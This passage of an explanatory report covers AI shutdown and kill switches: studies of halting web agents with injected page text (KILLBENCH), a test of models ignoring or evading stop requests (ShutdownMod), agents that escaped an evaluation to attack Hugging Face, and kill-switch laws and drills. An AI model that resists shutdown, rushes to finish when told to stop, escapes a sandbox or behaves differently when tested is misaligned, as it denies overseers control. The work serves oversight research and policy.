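- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AI.

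The fourth assumption, which concerns people, may be the weakest. Conitzer worries that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. Enbridge's controllers did something similar when they restarted their broken pipeline because they believed the alarms were harmless. Conitzer presents the idea as a possible addition to other safety methods and warns against relying on it alone.

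### Halting an agent through the pages it reads

The owner of a website that an AI agent is attacking usually has no access to the agent's servers or credentials. But the agent reads the site's pages, so the owner could place text there that makes it stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KILLBENCH, a set of tests that measure how well this works.

The tests used 550 malicious instructions in eight categories, such as harassment and collecting personal data, and four kinds of agent. One kind was instructed to ignore any signal to stop, and another ran on a model with its safety training removed. The researchers put the stopping text on the second page that each agent visited. Their main measure was the share of agents that halted as soon as they saw the text, before doing anything harmful, excluding agents that had already refused the task. They also gave agents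 250 harmless tasks to see whether the text stopped agents working for legitimate users.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents halted, average | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Text found by an automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| String optimised to trigger refusals | 3.7% | 48.4% |

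In the best combination of agent, model and text, 98 percent of agents halted, but the averages are much lower and depend heavily on the model. Across all four kinds of text, agents halted 46 percent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 9 percent on Gemma 4. When agents had instructions to ignore stop signals, even the best text halted 16 percent of them.

The texts also seriously disrupt legitimate use. The direct command worked about as well as the text from the automated search but left harmless agents almost unable to finish a task. Lee and colleagues conclude that none of the four texts can yet single out malicious agents. They suggest placing such text only on sensitive pages, like those for payments or bulk downloads.

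The halt rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because every agent that reached the second page saw the text. A real agent might never visit that page, and an attacker could filter the text out. The researchers ran each combination only once, tested only agents that browse the web, and did not check whether halting prevented the harm. Where a site owner can block the agent's connection, doing so seems more dependable because it does not need the agent's cooperation.

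### What shutdown tests show

Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, as Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues note in *ShutdownMod* (2026). Unclear instructions may explain part of this behaviour. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the interference in three leading models by telling them more clearly what to do.

Biyani and colleagues tested whether seven recent models stop when asked. They took recordings of agents doing programming work, inserted a stop request partway through and recorded the model's next response. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They tested each model on 150 recorded tasks and sessions, using six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

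Most models nearly always stopped. The highest rate of non-compliance was 11.7 percent, for the openly available Qwen 3.8 27B on one of three sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three. When models did not stop, they often explained that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that they had almost finished. One model hurried to finish when it was ordered to stop and warned that it had nearly used up its budget.

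Without the signature, Fable 5's non-compliance on the same tasks rose from 0 to 23 percent. But a stranger can halt an agent that obeys every stop request. When the researchers hid fake requests in files that the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one. Signatures did not ensure compliance, though. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

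Tests like these can prove that a behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because researchers choose the situations and may pick those most likely to cause trouble. An agent's reply agreeing to stop also doesn't prove that its processes have ended. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether an agent would try to keep its operator from sending a stop request.

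Good results need similar caution. In the developers' sessions, four of the models never failed to comply in 3,000 trials each. By the rule of three, this would put the failure rate below 0.1 percent, but the trials reused the same 50 sessions, so they provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

Unlike a valve, a model might also recognise a test and behave differently. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. For the developers' sessions, the average estimate rose from 0.43 to 0.79 once the transcript included the stop request. This increase is hard to interpret because the same two models gave transcripts of genuine use an average of 0.81.

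Asking the agent to stop is therefore unreliable as the only way to stop it. Whatever makes the agent misbehave may also make it ignore the request, so an independent stop path has to work without the agent's cooperation. The ordered stop of the store's agent meets this condition because it acts on the supervisor, the credentials and the processes. The administrator should also keep her shutdown plans out of any mailbox the agent can read.

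## What laws ask of an AI kill switch, and how one could be tested

A kill switch halts a system immediately from outside its normal controls. In debates about AI law, the term also covers a government's power to order a company to halt its system. A law can grant this power even if no one has built a working switch. For each rule, it therefore matters who must be able to stop what, who may give the order, and whether anyone must prove that the stop works.

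### The European Union: a stop button and a market recall

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. It would cover an AI system that chose the department store's staff, but probably not the agent that orders its umbrellas. The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state".

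The article therefore addresses two of the four claims, that the command takes effect and that the stopped condition is safe. It does not require anyone to confirm the stop from outside or to prevent a restart. The supplier must assess the system against the act before selling it. For most high-risk uses, the supplier may do this itself, without an outsider testing the stop button. According to the National Law Review, an amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

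Article 93 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to restrict such a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). This power concerns the supply of a model to customers, so it would be poorly suited to halting an internal evaluation like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Article 93 does not require companies to show in advance that they could carry out a recall.

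### American bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier and broader rule, SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. A full shutdown meant halting the training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The bill also called for yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best approach to protecting the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

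The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. DW reports that they introduced it a day after OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the Hugging Face incident. The bill would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers the system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would need the technical ability to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down.

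The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting two other officials and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

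The bill's text is narrower than its sponsors' description. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's emergency clause applies only after an incident has happened. The incident need not have done any damage, because the bill's definition of an incident includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

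After an order, the company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This would help check whether a system that appears to be off is actually off. The bill does not require a test before the first emergency, although the voluntary shutdown standards that the department would have to publish could recommend one. The bill also has no rule for lifting an order or approving a restart.

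Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. But a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. If a software error caused a kill switch to fail in an emergency, the company could try to use this clause as a defence.

The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Anadolu Agency suggests that the Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a covered incident, since it began in an evaluation. It might also have counted, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Under the bill, a company would not have to report that its model resisted shutdown in a test. Companies might test less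 if every bad result could bring a government order, so the exclusion has a reasonable purpose, but requiring companies to report such results without penalty would serve it too.

Senator John Kennedy wants every advanced AI model on sale in the United States to have a kill switch, and his AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to use it to the company. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected and blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A third proposal, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike the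 emergency clause in Lieu's bill, this power would not require an incident to have occurred first.

None of the three was law by early December 2026. Lieu's bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he wanted it passed before the new Congress begins in January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a Republican president. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord AI companies signed with President Trump in September relies largely on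 voluntary measures.

### California's proposal to verify shutdown in advance

States may act faster than Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In November, California's government published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends requiring developers to prove, before an emergency, that they can shut down their models. CalMatters reports that this requirement would apply to developers of large systems. The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), proposes that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed". Under the recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

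According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language news report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, companies under such a protocol would plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

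Those testers may not be fully independent. Rif Saurous, who works at the evaluator METR, told a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. To address this, the recommendations call for the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. The auditors would also give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report.

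The developer would have to contain a problem first, and the state would step in only if the company refused or could not act. UA.News reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

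These recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as a successful demonstration. An engineer who ends one process in front of an inspector has not shown that child agents and scheduled jobs would stop too.

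### What traders and satellite operators must be able to stop

EU financial firms that trade by algorithm have had a similar duty since 2018. A regulation known as RTS 6 requires them to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every market they use. They have to know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. Their compliance staff must at all times either have access to the function or be able to reach someone who does. The firms must also review their trading systems every year and test their plans for disruptions, including how they would shut down an algorithm without disturbing the market.

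A companion regulation requires the markets to have their own kill function, which they can use if a firm's systems have failed and the firm cannot cancel its orders. This gives each firm a second way to be stopped, controlled by another organisation. An AI service could have something similar if the businesses that receive an agent's orders could reject all of them at once.

Even a perfect kill function of this kind would have only partly helped Knight Capital, because cancelling the waiting orders would not have reversed completed trades or stopped the router from sending new orders.

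The Radio Regulations, an international treaty, require satellites to have devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the regulations call for it. Anyone with a suitable receiver can check whether a satellite has stopped transmitting, without relying on the operator's word. But the rule does not require regular tests, and a shutdown command won't work on a satellite that has stopped accepting commands. The communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding in April 2010 and kept transmitting for months. Its operator regained control in December, after the battery had run down and the satellite had reset itself.

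Both rules define a stop by an effect that outsiders can observe. In one, no orders are left on the market, and in the other, there is no radio signal. The American bill instead lists actions inside the company, such as stopping the model from running. A rule for AI agents could also require an observable effect, such as no further actions reaching anyone else's system.

| Rule | Who must be able to stop what | Who decides | Proof that it works |
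|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers, a high-risk system | The overseers | Assessment before sale, usually by the supplier |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A company, its model's supply in the EU | European Commission | None in advance |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A developer, training and all copies it controls | The developer | Yearly independent audit |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | A large AI company, its hosted system | Secretary of homeland security | Verification after an order |
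| AI Emergency Button Act (blocked in September) | A company, its advanced model | The company | Kennedy described none |
| California's 2026 proposal | A large developer, training, agents and access | The developer, then the state | Demonstration and periodic independent tests |
| RTS 6 | A trading firm, its unexecuted orders | The firm | Yearly review and tests |
| Radio Regulations | A satellite operator, its transmissions | The operator or its national authority | No regular test, but outsiders can listen |

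### Objections to kill-switch laws

Whoever can shut down an AI service could misuse that power. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. A homeland security secretary might act against a company for political reasons. An order could also cut off customers in other countries, who have no vote in the United States. The Logic's *U.S. Congress members propose an AI kill switch* notes that the Trump administration has tried to play down talk abroad that it has such a switch.

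Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process", and his bill does name the official, require a report to Congress and allow an appeal to a federal court. The bill is less clear about when an order would be justified. Read literally, its reference to a system pursuing an unintended goal could cover an agent that keeps ordering too much of a product. Leaving the decision to the company avoids political misuse but creates another conflict of interest, because the company loses money whenever its service is off. California makes the company responsible first and the state second, which is a sensible compromise if the state can quickly recognise a company's refusal.

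Most alarms could be false if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitoring system catches every real emergency, which happens once in ten years, and also raises one false alarm a year. Ten of every 11 alarms would then be false. Under Lieu's bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the secretary considered the request. The secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal, so a mistaken order could easily last most of a week.

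The order would stay in force during an appeal so that a company couldn't delay a stop by filing one. Milder first steps can reduce the harm from mistakes. The bill would have the department consider measures such as slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities, depending on how severe and immediate the risk is. As with staged shutdown in a refinery, starting with a milder step helps only if there is time for a second one.

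Rand Paul's objection concerns people who depend on AI: he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Requiring a switch in every small program would be excessive, and the House bill's thresholds exclude most such programs. But a hospital's software may run on a large model that the bill covers, so an order to shut down the model would also stop the software. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern for businesses.

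The bill addresses part of this problem. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and could require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version can have the same fault, as Knight found when it restored its old software. It is safer to have a backup from another supplier, or hospital wards that can work without the software for a day, which hospitals would have to practise themselves.

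An order to the developer cannot stop copies of published weights on other people's computers. SB 1047 dealt with this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled. Lieu's bill mainly covers hosted services, though when the department updates the definitions, it would have to consider how companies release their weights. Al Bayan reports that California's recommendations also acknowledge that models already running on independent servers are difficult to disable. A law that covers only hosted copies is still useful where most people use those copies.

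The Logic reports that AI companies have also argued that an imposed slowdown would help Chinese developers, who would not stop. This is a stronger argument against a long pause than against a kill switch. A company can maintain and test a switch while still developing its models, and would lose time only when someone used it.

### A drill for an AI service

The following example drill draws on the failures and tests in earlier sections. It is not an existing standard, and its company, time limits and results are invented.

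An AI company runs ordering agents for shops. For the drill, it sets aside 200 agents that use the same servers, supervisors and login systems as the rest of the service but can send orders only to test suppliers. An outside team operates the test suppliers and records each order on its own computers. The agents cannot read the plan for the drill. If the company's staff lose control, the outside team can also block the agents' network connection.

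Before the test starts, both sides write down the limits. Staff have 30 minutes from a severe alert to give the stop command. No action may reach a test supplier more than five minutes after that command. Measuring at the supplier captures any delay in revoking credentials or ending child agents. The company may not average the stopping times, because one agent that keeps placing orders for an hour fails the test even if the other 199 stop in ten seconds.

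The first drill is announced, so staff know it will begin on Tuesday at 10:00, and they follow the written procedure from the top. An announced drill is the safer way to find basic mistakes, such as a command that stopped working after the last update. It also lets customers practise their fallback. For example, a hospital that uses the company's other services might work from paper lists for two hours, with extra staff on duty.

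The second drill is unannounced and takes place at night. The outside team raises a realistic alert, and the engineer on call must decide what to do. The team has also deliberately left one supervisor running that doesn't appear on the engineer's control screen. It replaces agents that end and gives the replacements new keys. This tests whether staff look for evidence outside their own system. The drill excludes hospitals and other customers who could come to harm, because a test can itself cause an accident, as one did at Chernobyl.

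After the last action, the team waits to see whether anything restarts. If a leftover agent acts at random, on average once every four hours, the chance that it does nothing for *t* hours is e^(−*t*/4). After 12 hours this is about 5 percent, so the team would have had a 95 percent chance of noticing it. But a scheduled job does nothing until its set time. The company has jobs that run every night, so the team waits 26 hours. Once a year it waits eight days to catch weekly jobs as well.

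| Measure | Limit | Announced drill | Unannounced drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to stop command | 30 minutes | Not measured | 24 minutes |
| Stop command to last outgoing action | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Time the screen read "all stopped" while orders continued | 0 | 0 | 33 minutes |
| Outgoing actions in the next 26 hours | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the unannounced drill, the engineer made her decision in time, and two minutes later her screen listed all 200 agents as stopped. But the remaining supervisor kept replacing them. She did not check the suppliers' count until 28 minutes after her command, and then took seven minutes to find and suspend the supervisor. The following night, a scheduled job started an agent, which placed an order. Before the announced drill, a colleague had remembered to suspend that job, which the written procedure did not mention.

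The drill includes the return to service. A named person compares the agents' notes with the suppliers' records, so that no agent repeats an order that has already gone through, and then approves the restart. Staff clear the latch and wait ten minutes, during which nothing should start. They then start one agent, then ten, then the rest, and the outside team checks for duplicate orders at each stage.

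Any of these results would count as a failure:

- An action reaches a test supplier after the five-minute limit.
- Staff declare the service off while orders are still arriving.
- An agent starts during the waiting period, or starts when someone clears the latch.
- Staff succeed only by taking a step that is missing from the written procedure.
- A customer's fallback does not work, or the handover list omits an unfinished transaction.
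- The outside records are incomplete, so nobody can tell when the last action took place.

The announced drill also failed under these rules, although all its measured results were within the limits, because the colleague had filled a gap in the procedure from memory. The last rule may seem harsh, since a lost record does not prove that an agent was running, but without it a company could pass by losing its logs.

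Even monthly drills would be too few to prove a low failure rate, so they are mainly useful for finding faults. After fixing a fault, the company should repeat the same drill. It should then run another in which the outside team leaves a different supervisor running, because staff will look first where they found the last fault.
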